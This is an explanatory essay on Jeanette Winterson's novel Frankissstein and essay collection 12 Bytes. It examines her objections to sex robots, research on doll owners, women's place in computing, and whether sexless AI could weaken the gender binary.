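# Jeanette Winterson on Sex Robots, Gender and Whether AI Can Leave the Binary Behind

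## What are Frankissstein and 12 Bytes, and what do they have to do with AI?

Jeanette Winterson (born 1959) is a British novelist and essayist. Her novel *Frankissstein: A Love Story* (2019) and her essay collection *12 Bytes* (2021) both deal at length with artificial intelligence and gender. In both, she complains that sexbots (her usual word for sex robots, meaning sex dolls with some robotics or AI added) and a technology industry run mostly by men carry old sexism into new machines. She is more hopeful about non-biological intelligence, a mind that does not depend on a living body. Such a mind would have no sex, and Winterson thinks that living alongside it could loosen the binary, the division of people into two fixed kinds, male and female, with a role attached to each.

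Winterson challenged fixed gender in her fiction long before she wrote about AI. Ash (2023), in *Jeanette Winterson wants more life*, points to *Written on the Body* (1992) and *The PowerBook* (2000), novels whose characters have no defined gender. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Winterson, Jeanette* cites *The Passion* (1987), where the protagonists change sex and gender as they pass through time. According to the same entry, she had already drawn on *Frankenstein* in *Boating for Beginners* (1985), where a pleasure-boat owner called Noah creates a God in passages based on the making of the monster.

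A robot first appears in Winterson's fiction in *The Stone Gods* (2007). Spike is a "Robo sapiens", the most advanced member of a spaceship's crew, and she calls gender "a human concept". Her builders nevertheless gave her the looks of a film star, and the male astronauts used her for sex. In *Radical and Regressive*, Devanny (2026) reads Spike as a machine that might have escaped gender but did not, because the people in charge of the technology could not imagine one without it. Devanny also describes AI in Winterson's novels as the "inevitable perpetuation" of women's oppression. That description fits Spike well enough, but it fits the later essays less well because Winterson keeps insisting there that things could go differently.

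### A novel in two centuries

*Frankissstein* alternates between two stories. The earlier one opens in 1816, in a house Lord Byron has rented by Lake Geneva. Mary Shelley, who narrates these chapters, is there with the poet Percy Shelley, whom she will soon marry, and the physician John Polidori. Rain keeps them indoors, and Byron challenges his guests to invent supernatural stories. Mary begins *Frankenstein*, her novel about a scientist who makes a living creature out of dead bodies.

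In *Frankissstein* (Winterson, 2019), Polidori insists during a late-night debate that the dead are gone and that no corpse has any hope of resurrection. *Ian Mond Reviews Frankissstein by Jeanette Winterson* describes another of these debates, in which Polidori and Byron maintain that the spark of life is male. Before a computer appears in the book, the characters have therefore already raised two questions central to the modern story, whether a mind can outlast its body and whether whatever animates a body has a sex. The strand that begins in 1816 also follows Mary into later life, when she may meet her own Victor Frankenstein in an asylum, and briefly shows Byron's daughter, the mathematician Ada Lovelace, at work on an algorithm.

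The second story is set in Britain at the time of Brexit, with excursions to America, and nearly every character is somebody's double. The narrator, a doctor named Ry Shelley, is Mary's double. Ry is trans, meaning that their gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Ry describes a life of "doubleness" rather than of one gender, which is close to what many people mean by non-binary, a gender that is not simply male or female. Critics differ on Ry's pronoun. Mond uses "he", while Devers (2019), in *Weird science*, says Ry prefers "they".

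Ry's lover is Victor Stein, a famous professor of AI and a transhumanist, someone who believes people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including ageing and death. He is named after Victor Frankenstein, which makes him the only one in the cast whose counterpart is fictional. As the Los Angeles Times' *‘Frankissstein’ author Jeanette Winterson gives new life to the monster* points out, this lets Mary Shelley's counterpart, Ry, fall in love with the counterpart of a character Shelley invented.

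Ron Lord, a Welsh businessman who makes sexbots, is the modern Lord Byron, whose title becomes Ron's surname. Margaret Atwood hints, in a comment on the publisher Grove Atlantic's *Frankissstein* page, that the modern Byron "does not come out of it well". Claire, an evangelical Christian who sees a religious use for Ron's products, recalls Claire Clairmont, Mary's stepsister and the mother of one of Byron's daughters. Polidori becomes Polly D, a *Vanity Fair* journalist with strong misgivings about Victor's work.

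Only part of the plot matters for the later arguments. Ry goes to a robotics exhibition and interviews Ron, who proudly explains his dolls at length. Victor lectures to admiring audiences on a future in which intelligence, and perhaps consciousness, no longer needs a body. In private, he runs experiments involving frozen human heads in a network of underground tunnels. The novel draws here on cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope that later technology will revive them, and one of its settings is a cryonics facility in Arizona.

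Ron pays for Victor's project. This is the plot turn that matters most for Winterson's thinking about gender, because it makes the bodiless future depend on money from the trade in artificial women. Ry raises a separate doubt, telling Victor that moving a mind out of its body would leave human vanity, prejudice and cruelty unchanged.

### Twelve essays by an enthusiast

*12 Bytes* came out two years after the novel, on 22 July 2021, according to Penguin's *12 Bytes* page (2021). In the introduction to *12 Bytes* (2023 paperback), Winterson traces the book to 2009, when she read *The Singularity Is Near* by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicts that machines will become more intelligent than humans and that people will use technology to transcend their biological limits. Winterson read the book twice, "once for the sense and once for the detail", and then followed the subject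 for years through science magazines and the financial press, but felt she was still missing the larger picture. She wanted to know, among other things, why so few women seemed to take an interest in computing, and whether that had always been so.

Her aim, she writes, is modest: to interest readers who imagine that AI has nothing to do with them. She calls herself an enthusiast for AI, though not an uncritical one. The twelve essays fall into four groups, which Publishers Weekly's *12 Bytes* review lists as the past, "what's your superpower", "sex and other stories", and the future. Winterson ranges over the Industrial Revolution, Buddhism, vampires, Ada Lovelace and a great deal else. Three of the essays bear directly on gender:

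- "Hot for a Bot" is about the history and marketing of sex dolls, and about what a partner who cannot refuse may do to the men who buy one.
- "Fuck the Binary" is about whether AI could help people to live without ranking one another by gender and race.
- "The Future Isn't Female" is about gender bias in computing, meaning a systematic difference in how the field treats women and men, and about why so few women work there.

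The word "binary" has a different meaning in computing than it does in discussions of gender. A bit, the smallest unit of data, has the value 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte, the unit in the title of *12 Bytes*. Storing data this way does not limit a computer to two genders. When the computer scientist Toby Walsh shared a stage with Winterson in UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI*, he played on the two meanings by telling her he was "a very binary person" because he had spent his life among zeros and ones.

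Winterson wrote the essays before OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The paperback has an additional chapter, but it also predates ChatGPT by some weeks, since London Review Bookshop's *12 Bytes* (2022) listing dates that edition to 13 October. Her account of what the machines can do therefore reflects the technology of the time, though her account of who builds them, and for whom, does not depend on any particular product. Keane (2025), in *A Dozen More Bytes*, picks out one of her examples, the sex doll Harmony, whose maker offers a moving, talking head with a programmable personality. That was a novelty when Winterson was writing, but fluent conversation with a machine has since become ordinary.

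At the end of her introduction, Winterson proposes that AI stand for "alternative intelligence", meaning another kind of mind rather than a fake one, instead of "artificial intelligence", the term the American researcher John McCarthy coined in the mid-1950s. She has kept using the phrase since. In her *Guardian* article *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful* (2025), she calls McCarthy's term old-fashioned because most things in modern life, from food to flying, are already artificial or unnatural. On stage with Walsh, she said more bluntly that humanity has made a mess of the world and needs alternatives, so she would rather see AI "do it a bit differently" than have engineers align it with human values through training.

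Keane objects that Winterson never defines intelligence, and that human intelligence is itself plural, since some people think well in words and others in numbers, movement, music or feeling. The objection is a good one, because "alternative" means little unless readers know what it is an alternative to. Winterson's phrase works better as a statement of what she wants from AI than as a description of it. She wants a mind free of human habits, especially the habit of sorting people by sex.

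### Who is speaking

Winterson speaks for herself in the essays but not in the novel. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what she thinks about AI, because Victor and Ron voice positions that she may mock, share or leave open, and the dialogue alone does not always make clear which.

Ron clearly doesn't speak for Winterson, though Mond suspects, probably rightly, that she greatly enjoyed writing him. Devanny reads his sales talk as satirical exaggeration, and in "Hot for a Bot" Winterson, writing as herself, condemns the kind of product he sells.

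It is harder to say how closely Victor's views match Winterson's. They disagree about cryonics. In a podcast interview, Penguin's *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson*, she ruled out having herself frozen and called the method "the cassette tape of death technology". But her reason was that uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, would make a stored body pointless, so she rejected Victor's method while keeping much of his goal. With Walsh she was more cautious about uploading, saying that an uploaded mind would be "very partial" because so much of human understanding comes through the body. She also told the same audience that AI has "no sex, no gender", which sounds like something from Victor's lectures.

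These are spoken remarks, so they deserve a little less weight than a sentence Winterson revised for print. Ash, who interviewed her before an audience in Oxford, found that Winterson preferred to improvise and that some of her replies had no discernible connection to the question.

Ry's doubts are close to ones Winterson has expressed herself. The Sydney Review of Books quotes a passage from *12 Bytes* in which she asks what good an enhanced body would be to people who are still "violent, greedy, intolerant, racist, sexist, patriarchal". Ry says much the same to Victor. Mond reads Ry's side of the argument as the message of the whole novel, that technology has never been much good at making people better. Devers ends on optimism instead, and describes both Winterson and Victor as optimists. Both critics are partly right. The two lovers seem to voice opposing sides of an argument Winterson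 has not resolved for herself, so a line from either one is weak evidence of her settled view unless an essay or interview supports it.

Devanny calls Winterson's speculative fiction a type of "thought experiment", a way of playing out what a technology might do to the people who live with it. Through Ry, readers of the novel learn how a sexbot pitch sounds to somebody whose body Ron refuses to take seriously. An essay could make the same point, but readers would be less likely to feel it. A thought experiment cannot show that the imagined future is likely, though. Winterson invented Ron's customers, so their enthusiasm proves nothing about real ones.

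The essays mix claims that readers can check with claims that nobody can check yet. University statistics can confirm or refute Winterson's statement, quoted in a review on Barnes & Noble's *12 Bytes* page, that the number of women taking computing degrees is falling. No statistic can test her suggestion, quoted by Keane, that the metaverse (a shared virtual world in which people would live partly through digital bodies) may be "the next step on our evolutionary journey". The Sydney Review of Books observes that her optimism comes less from the evidence than from choice, because AI is not going away and she sees no other way forward. Bad news about the technology industry is therefore evidence against her predictions, but it does little to weaken her reason for hoping.

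## Why does Winterson object to sex robots?

Winterson is enthusiastic about AI, but not about sexbots. She attacked them first through comedy in *Frankissstein*, where Ron Lord explains his dolls to Ry, and then in her own voice in the essay "Hot for a Bot". Most of what the essay complains about is already in the novel, where Ron presents it as a selling point.

### Ron Lord's sales talk

Ron has recently divorced and moved back in with his mother, who helps him with the business. His pitch at a robotics exhibition in Memphis runs for ten pages. Sergent (2019), in *Jeanette Winterson's exhilarating feminist reboot of Frankenstein*, enjoyed the pitch enough to wish that Winterson wrote plays.

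Ron describes the production line, where the torsos arrive first on overhead wires, followed by the arms and then the legs, which are slightly longer than a human's. "This is fantasy, not nature, so you can have what you want," he says. The dolls are also light, which "makes a man feel strong". In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor starts building a female companion for his creature and gives up in horror, whereas Ron produces his dolls in a factory.

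He offers "trade-ins and upgrades", as a car dealer might. Much later, the novel presents a vision of "girls" who never get old or ill and who would "always be saying yes and never saying no". Devanny points out that the word "girls" gives the speaker a patronising authority over women before he has made any claim about them.

Ron also has a theory of the sexes. As Sergent summarises it, men want only intercourse and women have no interest in sex. He thinks women's emancipation can be a problem for a man, and he regards his dolls as a public service to customers who are old, ugly, ill or broke. According to UnHerd, he argues that access to silicone women will solve the problem of rape and sexual abuse. This follows from his theory, because if men must have sex and women don't want it, rape results from a shortage of sex that a manufacturer can relieve by making dolls.

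Ry says nothing, but Ron undermines his own case by boasting that the dolls cannot refuse sex. He presents this as a remedy for rape, though rape means ignoring a refusal and the dolls have no way to give one. UnHerd's reviewer, who had written elsewhere about the effects of paying for sex, found much of the book funny but thought the dolls' compliance should frighten any woman who has lived through sexual coercion.

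Reviewers disagree about how foolish Ron is. UnHerd calls him an "unreconstructed sexist" and says he has the funniest lines. Murad (2019), in *More Than Human*, finds him "almost a caricature" and also "surprisingly astute". Both descriptions are fair, because Ron knows nothing about women but knows his customers well enough to have the dolls ask how their day was. He also worries about Welsh factory workers after Brexit, which Sergent connects with the historical Byron's sympathy for the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods.

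Ron can also seem astute because serious people make some of the same arguments without his swagger. Psychologists have discussed whether a doll could give a potentially dangerous man a harmless outlet, and defenders of sex robots do talk about lonely people. Winterson makes these arguments sound ridiculous by giving them to Ron, but he could still be right about some of them, so the satire cannot settle whether the dolls do harm.

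### The case in her own voice

"Hot for a Bot" begins by acknowledging that sex dolls are not new, since French manufacturers were selling rubber ones in the 1850s. Winterson objects to how companies now present them, as alternatives to sex workers, then to a relationship with a woman, and finally to women altogether. She also wants the A in AI to stand for "alternative", but she means a kind of intelligence that humans lack, whereas the sexbot companies mean a woman without the inconvenient traits.

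She had made the same point more bluntly in 2019, when she told Kirkus Reviews that many men think fembots "serve women right". Others believe the machines will help men to socialise, which she called "rubbish". "It is a way of writing women out," she said.

Winterson also objects to the lack of consent. A doll cannot say no, so its owner knows that every encounter will end the way he wants. She calls this dangerous and draws attention to the verb "own".

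Winterson is concerned with what the man gets used to, so her objection doesn't depend on the doll having a will to override. Because the doll looks like a woman, answers to a woman's name and asks about his day, he is more likely to carry his expectations of it into his next relationship than he would be with an object like a pillow.

Some manufacturers already build dolls that refuse, in a limited sense, and the result is worse. Stubbings, in *The internet of things*, cites a passage where Winterson describes dolls programmed to simulate resistance so that the owner "can simulate rape". The owner has paid for the refusal as a feature, and he still gets what he wants. It is hard to see how any product could avoid this problem, because a machine that was really free to refuse its owner would also be free to leave.

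Winterson objects to the sex robot industry because men keep the money and the power, as they do in most of the wider technology business, and because the gender roles that the dolls act out are invented and unrealistic. She writes that, "judging from the data", too many men prefer a compliant artificial female to a woman with her own mind and body.

She concedes that sexbots could make the sex industry safer, given the risks that sex workers now run, which is close to part of Ron's pitch. They could also help couples who find monogamy a strain, or who are happy together apart from a lack of sex and might otherwise separate. But she still concludes that sexbots have less to do with new technology than with "backward-looking sexism and gender-stereotyping".

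Thomas-Corr (2021) reports in *Jeanette Winterson's vision of the future of AI is messianic* that Winterson fantasises about a gang of feminist programmers secretly reprogramming the dolls for a "Revenge of the Doll". Winterson is joking, but the fantasy shows that even when she objects to a machine, she would rather change it than destroy it.

### Are the dolls themselves sexist?

Winterson argues that sexbots express sexism and that they make their owners worse. Anybody can judge the first claim by looking at the products and the advertising, but testing the second requires studying the owners.

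The claim about the products is the easier one to defend. DeFalco (2023), in *What Do Sex Robots Want?*, examines two real models, Harmony and Roxxxy, and argues that sex robots are very conventional, not perverse as people think. Makers choose every detail, down to the eyelashes and skin tone, so a robot's femininity can't be attributed to nature. They choose to make a young, petite, usually light-skinned woman who looks permanently available. DeFalco compares the design to a flat plate on a door. People can see from the plate's shape that they should push, and they can see just as clearly from a sex robot's shape what it is for and who it is meant for.

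One counter-argument to Winterson's objection to the dolls' looks is that makers are following men's taste, some of it perhaps evolved. Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022) note in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals who own sex dolls* that popular dolls have proportions that men in many cultures find attractive. That may explain the dolls' body shape, but it doesn't explain why companies would sell a doll as a replacement for women, which is what Winterson minds most.

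DeFalco agrees with Winterson about what the dolls express but finds them less alarming, and calls the panic over sex robots "misdirected critique". DeFalco thinks that the machines upset people because they make explicit what films and advertising imply, and that they are more likely to reinforce existing sexual norms than to change them. This is a useful corrective to "Hot for a Bot", which could leave a reader disgusted by a small, expensive trade but comfortable with the wider culture it copies.

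Spike, the robot the astronauts used for sex in *The Stone Gods*, shows both sides of this disagreement. When the narrator, Billie Crusoe, asks about her film-star looks, Spike answers, "They thought I would be good for boys on the mission." Billie protests that Spike was also the crew's most advanced member. "I'm still a woman," says Spike. Being cleverer than the men did not protect her from them, which counts strongly against the hope that greater machine intelligence will bring better treatment by itself.

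DeFalco is more interested in the relationship that Billie, who is a lesbian, then begins with Spike, although the law forbids sex with robots. At first Billie describes Spike as she would a beautiful human. Later she describes Spike's polymer skin and titanium skeleton, and comes to love her as "another life-form". When the two are stranded on a freezing planet, Spike asks Billie to take her body apart to save power, and Billie does so until only Spike's head is left in her lap. DeFalco calls this "queer use", the theorist Sara Ahmed's phrase for the use of a thing in ways, or by people, that its makers did not intend.

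Other writers have tended to give the artificial woman a weapon. In the coda to *Artificial Women*, Wosk describes Emilie Collyer's play *The Good Girl*, in which a robot prostitute attacks her user, and Samantha Hunt's story "Love Machine", in which the doll is packed with explosives. Winterson instead gives Spike a love story, which requires her to have a mind, and no doll on the market has one. In 2019, DeFalco encountered Harmony's head mounted on a metal rod at an exhibition in Dublin. It fluttered its eyelids, gave a few stock answers and failed to meet her gaze. Readers can therefore learn more from Spike about the people who build artificial women than about the products they can currently make.

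### Do the dolls make men worse?

When Winterson called the outcome dangerous, hardly anyone had studied it. Harper and Lievesley's *Sex Doll Ownership* (2020) found an "almost complete absence of empirical research" into how dolls and robots affect their owners' attitudes and behaviour. Her prediction was reasonable, but she wrote it as though it were an established fact.

Harper and colleagues then ran the first systematic comparison. They recruited 158 men who owned adult-like dolls, mostly through online forums, and 135 men who did not, through a website that pays people to answer surveys. The men read scenarios of rape, sexual assault and harassment, imagined themselves as the perpetrator, and rated how aroused they would be, how much they would enjoy it and whether they would do the same. Owners and non-owners scored about the same, averaging 1.74 and 1.82 on a scale from 1 to 7.

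The attitude scores seem to support Winterson more. Owners were more inclined to see women as sex objects (2.12 against 1.89 on a five-point scale), to feel entitled to sex (2.10 against 1.95) and to regard women as unknowable (2.88 against 2.63). The gaps are modest, and both groups averaged below the middle of the scale.

Harper and colleagues give more prominence to another finding, that owners were less prone to sexual aggression than non-owners after adjustment for the men's attitudes, personality and other traits. But if owning a doll makes a man see women as objects, as Winterson fears, then adjusting for that attitude removes part of the effect she is worried about. The men were also reporting on themselves, and the owners had good reason to present themselves well, because the forum advertisements had told them that the survey would test whether society's beliefs about them were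 accurate.

Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss compared 104 doll owners who treated the doll as a toy with 113 who treated it as a partner. The partner group was moderately more hostile towards women and more likely to say that using the doll had changed their attitudes to women. Seeing women as objects partly explained the link between treating a doll as human and hostility towards women. Desbuleux told PsyPost, in *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals who consider dolls to be their ideal romantic partner* (2022), that the study could not establish cause, and that dolls might "merely reflect a sexualized and objectifying society".

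This result fits Winterson's argument in an unexpected way. The men who thought of their doll as somebody were more hostile than those who used it as a thing, and makers are trying to encourage men to see dolls as somebody when they add a voice and a personality.

The newest study, *Prevalence of first- and second-wave digisexualities in Germany* (Desbuleux, Desbuleux and Fuss, 2025), is a national online survey of German adults. According to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed, 3.9% had used a realistic doll or a sex robot, and this use was associated with higher scores for compulsive sexual behaviour. Ordinary pornography use was too, so it is hard to blame the dolls in particular. An older German survey, cited in *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* (2020), found that 9% of men and 2% of women had ever used a sex doll. Neither figure supports Winterson's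 remark that too many men prefer an artificial female, because having used a doll or robot doesn't show a preference for it.

So far there is some evidence that doll owners hold slightly worse attitudes to women, but none that they are more inclined to assault anyone. None of this research followed the same men from before they bought a doll until some years afterwards, so it can't show whether the doll changed their attitudes or the attitudes came first.

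That leaves room for a decent case in favour of sex robots. David Levy, author of *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), has argued that robots would greatly benefit the millions of people who cannot form good relationships. The doll owners in the study by Harper and colleagues fit that description in some respects. A fifth were separated or divorced, against 3% of the comparison group, and after adjusting for other traits, they were less confident in themselves as sexual partners. Earlier surveys suggest that about one owner in three has a doll mainly for reasons other than sex, such as company or photography. If a doll comforts a man like that and nobody is hurt, taking it away from him would require strong evidence.

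Desbuleux and Fuss found more hostility among the owners who wanted a companion, which is a problem for Levy. The case for sex robots would also be more convincing if companies designed them for a wider range of lonely people. DeFalco wonders what the machines would be like if queer, trans, elderly or disabled women designed them for themselves, but thinks the cost of building a robot makes this unlikely.

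### From dolls to chatbots

In 2026 nobody sells a fully animated sex robot like the one in Ron's sales talk. Customers can buy a realistic doll with some robotics, usually in the head, so that it can talk, change its expression and respond to touch. DeFalco put the average price at around $10,000. Realbotix, the company behind Harmony, announced a male model called Henry in 2018, but the typical product is still female.

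Software has developed much faster than sex robots. A companion chatbot acts as a friend or lover by text or voice. It has no physical body and costs far less than a doll. Many users are women, and "alternatives to women" is a poor description of a chatbot that a woman uses as a boyfriend.

Some of Winterson's complaints still apply to chatbot companions. A chatbot companion is built to please, and when it declines a request, it is usually because of the company's rules. The company also keeps the money and the power, perhaps more than it would with a doll. A man who buys a doll at least has it in his house, while a chatbot's maker can change its personality overnight or shut it down.

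Winterson is surprisingly relaxed about this sort of attachment in another *12 Bytes* essay, "My Bear Can Talk". She answers the objection that a machine has no human body by saying that much of what matters in modern life has no body either. Children talk to teddy bears and love them. She expects robots to serve as "transitional objects" while humans get used to living with minds unlike their own. Psychologists use the term for things, such as teddy bears, that help a child become independent.

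Winterson welcomes an artificial friend but condemns an artificial girlfriend, and it isn't obvious that she can consistently do both. A *Book Review* on a personal blog finds her argument weak where she turns from fembots for men to mechanical lovers for women. If she judges the two differently, she is not alone. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use*, describes a study in which people felt more disgust at men who used sex toys, chatbots or robots than at women who did.

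Winterson's best defence is an argument about men's power over women, the one she develops least in the passage on consent. If that power is the danger, the man with the doll and the woman with the chatbot boyfriend are different cases. A man who gets used to obedience at home may go on to manage, hire or marry women in a society that has often told him to expect obedience from them, while a woman who gets used to an obliging chatbot has not been taught to expect the same from men. If the danger is instead that a partner who always agrees is bad for anyone's character, she is as much at risk as he is, and sexism has little to do with it.

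## Can AI built mostly by men move beyond male and female?

Sexbots are the most obvious product of an industry that men run, but Winterson also objects to how few women build AI of any kind. She begins with the history of computing, because women worked in the field from the start and later accounts often left them out.

### The women who came first

In the essay "Love(lace) Actually", Winterson describes how Ada Lovelace came to work with the inventor Charles Babbage on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he designed but never built. She connects Lovelace with the women who worked, without credit, on ENIAC, an American electronic computer of the 1940s. *12 Bytes* also features Grace Hopper in the United States, Stephanie "Steve" Shirley in Britain, and Katherine Johnson, a mathematician who calculated flight paths for NASA. Poole (2021), in *The AI future looks positively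 rosy*, remarks that today's "tech-bro coders" might be surprised to learn that they owe their jobs to women like these.

Thomas-Corr found this history fairly familiar, and by 2021 it was, but Winterson needs it to answer people who think women are naturally bad with computers. "Men invented the geek-gene," she writes in a line Stubbings quotes, "and then worshipped it as God-given."

The best evidence against a geek gene is how fast women's share of computing degrees has changed. *The Secret History of Women in Coding* (Thompson, 2019) reports that their share in the United States more than doubled in a decade, reached 37.1% in 1983–84 and then fell. Genes cannot change that quickly, so the explanation must lie in how schools, families and employers treated the subject.

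Winterson's claim that fewer women are taking computing degrees was out of date when she wrote it, at least in the United States. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, women earned about 18% of bachelor's degrees in computing around 2010 and a little over 20% in the early 2020s. Because the subject was growing fast, the number of women graduating more than doubled over the same period. But women's share was still far below its 1984 level, which matters more for her argument.

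She also says that 80% of AI engineers are men, a figure Keane repeats. In 2018, the World Economic Forum used LinkedIn data to estimate that 78% of AI professionals were men. Its estimate for 2023 was about 70%. These estimates depend heavily on who counts as an AI professional, so the difference may not mean much, but women are well under half in both.

### From the data to the machine

Winterson thinks the shortage of women in AI affects the machines as well as the women. She treats the data sets AI learns from as a kind of story, and Stubbings reports that she worries these stories are "overwhelmingly male-authored and male-centric". A system trained on them will tend to reproduce their assumptions. People may then trust its output more than they would trust a man with the same opinions, because computers seem impartial.

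Winterson calls machine learning "misogynist, racist, sexist" in *Jeanette Winterson and Mark O’Connell on the Future of Humanity*, a 2019 written exchange with O’Connell, who wrote a book about transhumanists. She says the worst of it is that people learn to think of machines as objective. She also worries that after a century of gains in the West, women could become second-class citizens again.

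In *Frankissstein*, Winterson uses the real example of Amazon, which stopped using software to sift job applications because it kept choosing men over women. Martori (2022) quotes the passage in *Heteronormative Technology*. Reuters had reported in 2018 that the software marked down CVs that included the word "women's". It had learned to do this from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, without anyone writing a rule against hiring women.

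The Amazon case supports Winterson's point about data more than her point about who builds AI. An all-female team could have trained the same software on the same CVs and got the same result. They might have checked for the problem sooner, which is a good reason to hire them.

This limits what her remedy can achieve. In Publishers Weekly's *Just Biology* (2019), Winterson said that the future "could be a new exclusion zone for women" and advised, "if you have daughters, teach them to code." Reviewsphere reports that she also urged an audience at the Edinburgh book festival to educate their daughters, so that men would not decide the future alone. This is sensible advice for a family, but women's share of computing degrees fell after 1984 even though many women had already shown they could do the work, so a shortage of capable girls was probably not the main problem. Programmers also rarely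 decide what their company sells. Winterson partly recognised this in the exchange with O'Connell, when she asked for regulation and said nobody should leave technology to "socially stunted white boys and corporate greed".

### Victor's lecture and Winterson's essay

Victor Stein, a character in *Frankissstein*, voices the most confident version of Winterson's hope. In a public lecture that Devanny discusses, he says that "binaries belong to our carbon-based past" and that the future is AI, not biology. Someone in the audience asks, "Will women be the first casualties of obsolescence in your brave new world?" Victor replies that AI "need not replicate outmoded gender prejudices". He imagines a world with no labels at all, including male and female, black and white, and rich and poor.

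Victor's answer is less reassuring than it sounds. He says that AI "need not" copy old prejudices, which is plainly true, but then describes a world in which it *will not*, without giving a reason for the change. His list of labels also oddly puts being poor alongside male and female. Losing the body might affect male and female, which have some connection with it, but being poor is mainly a matter of not having money, and somebody would have to pay for the computer an uploaded mind runs on.

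When Winterson performed this scene in Edinburgh, she read Victor's part while recorded voices asked the worried questions. She clearly enjoys his confidence. But when she makes the case speaking for herself, she gives a different and better account of where the binary comes from.

In "Fuck the Binary", Winterson writes, "Humans are not Nature/Nurture. Humans are narrative." She means that people live by the stories they tell about themselves. She sees the binary as one of those stories, which people can change, whereas Victor thinks it comes from biology. She argues that AI is a tool for now and that how people use their tools depends on the dominant story, so "breaking the binary as the dominant narrative is an urgent business". If they manage it, AI could be "a portal into a value-free gender and race experience".

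Winterson hopes for this but says only that it "could" happen. She warns that "unless we can change the fixed ideas in our heads," technology and AI could easily become the disaster that many people fear. Victor expects the technology to end the old categories, but Winterson thinks people have to do much of that work themselves.

She was just as careful in her 2019 interview with Kirkus Reviews. She was annoyed that people were so keen to make their AI male or female, and asked why anyone would gender "nonbiological self-created life-forms". She said trans people were becoming more prominent just as humans were about to start sharing the planet with a new kind of being, and that together "this could be a real fuck-the-binary moment. It could be." She hoped that small children might grow up without needing to define themselves in such "worn-out ways", but she also said, "We're bad at making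 the good stay good."

By the time *12 Bytes* came out, she had a clearer idea of what might go wrong, and it didn't depend on how clever the machines became. She told Cripps (2022), in *Jeanette Winterson*, that there was "no need to genderise" robots and that it was a good time for people to consider "letting all this gender business go". But "the miserable part of me", she said, suspected that politicians such as Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán would win, and that social progress could vanish "in a heartbeat".

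### Where the argument is weak

Winterson doesn't set out her hope as a formal argument, but it needs something like these four steps:

1. The division between male and female began with differences between human bodies.
2. A non-biological intelligence has no such body, so it has no sex.
3. It will therefore have no gender, meaning no masculine or feminine role.
4. People who live with minds that have no gender will become less attached to the binary themselves.

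The first two steps are reasonable, but the third does not follow from them. Winterson's essay helps explain why. If gender were purely biological, as Victor's lecture implies, a machine without a body might well escape it. But if gender is largely a story, as Winterson argues, a machine can pick it up from people's stories without having a body. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by processing enormous quantities of human writing.

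Research on language models supports this objection. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and nine language models. Women appeared younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age gap between men and women at work. ChatGPT has no sex, but it had still absorbed a common prejudice about job applicants. When asked to write and assess CVs, it made women younger and less experienced and gave higher ratings to older men.

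That result applies to the models the researchers tested. A later version might do better on the same task, since developers can train a model to avoid a particular bias. In Marketplace's *What is artificial intelligence doing to human relationships?* (2021), Winterson said that AI exaggerates the prejudices in its data and so gives people an "uncomfortable reflecting mirror" in which to see their own. This is one of her better reasons for hope, because an employer can run thousands of invented CVs through a program and measure how it treats women, which is much harder to do with a manager. But this only helps if someone chooses to run the test and acts on the result.

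Designers can also give a machine a gender on purpose. Winterson told O'Connell it was "a pity" that companies had done this with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. *Frankissstein* mentions Sophia, a robot that Hanson Robotics gave a woman's name and face. Saudi Arabia made it a citizen in 2017, and according to a line in the novel, Sophia now has more rights than any Saudi woman. Sexbots and Spike, the robot in *The Stone Gods*, are more extreme examples of the same choice. Companies could solve this problem fairly easily if they wanted to, by offering a neutral name and voice.

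Even then, users might supply a gender themselves. Wong and Kim (2023) tested this in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, when ChatGPT had neither a face nor a voice. Across five studies with 1,552 participants, people were more likely to see it as male than female. They did so whether or not they had first seen it do a typical task, such as summarising a text, and also when asked to name it. The tendency could reverse when the researchers highlighted its ability to offer emotional support.

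These people seem to have chosen a gender to suit the job, male for providing information and female for giving comfort. This counts against the third step, since ChatGPT was close to the ungendered machine that Winterson wanted. It does suggest that people's impressions are easy to shift, although in these studies they shifted from one gender to the other.

The fourth step is harder to test, because researchers would have to follow people for years. Thomas-Corr raised a good objection to it in 2021, that even a hyper-intelligent machine would enter a world of human "laws, tastes and taboos". People already live with many sexless things, yet they still assign a gender to some of them, often calling ships "she". A machine that talks back might affect people more than a ship does, but it could just as easily reinforce their habit of sorting the world into male and female.

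### Hopeful, hopeless or naive about power?

Critics disagree about how much hope Winterson offers. Devanny finds AI "radical" in Victor's lecture, where it could free people from categories based on the body, but "regressive" in the treatment of Spike and the marketing of Ron's dolls. Devanny reads the novels as cautionary tales that show the disaster Winterson warns of in her essays. This reading explains why the novels and essays differ in mood without forcing Winterson into a single position.

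Martori is much gloomier and calls Winterson's view of technological progress "quite hopeless". In Martori's reading, "heteronormative technology", which takes heterosexual men's desires as its standard, is the past, present and future of society. This makes Winterson sound bleaker than she is. Martori quotes *12 Bytes* only from its discussion of sex dolls, where Winterson is at her angriest, and doesn't use "Fuck the Binary" in the argument.

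Martori's article is more troubling for Winterson as an argument about gender. Martori draws on feminist theory to argue that powerful men define themselves against an "Other", somebody they are not, and that women have traditionally filled this role. The binary is hard to break because both sides would lose a long-standing identity without it. On this view, a robot that looks like a woman just gives men a new Other. Winterson hopes that a new kind of being will make the old categories look silly, but people may put it into one of them, particularly if they benefit from those categories.

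Keane objects to the word "tool". He notes that Winterson sometimes calls AI tools "neutral", or says that what matters is how people use the technology. He cites the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who argued that printing, radio and television were never neutral because they changed the people who used them. Keane says mobile phones have done the same by changing how people remember things and find their way around.

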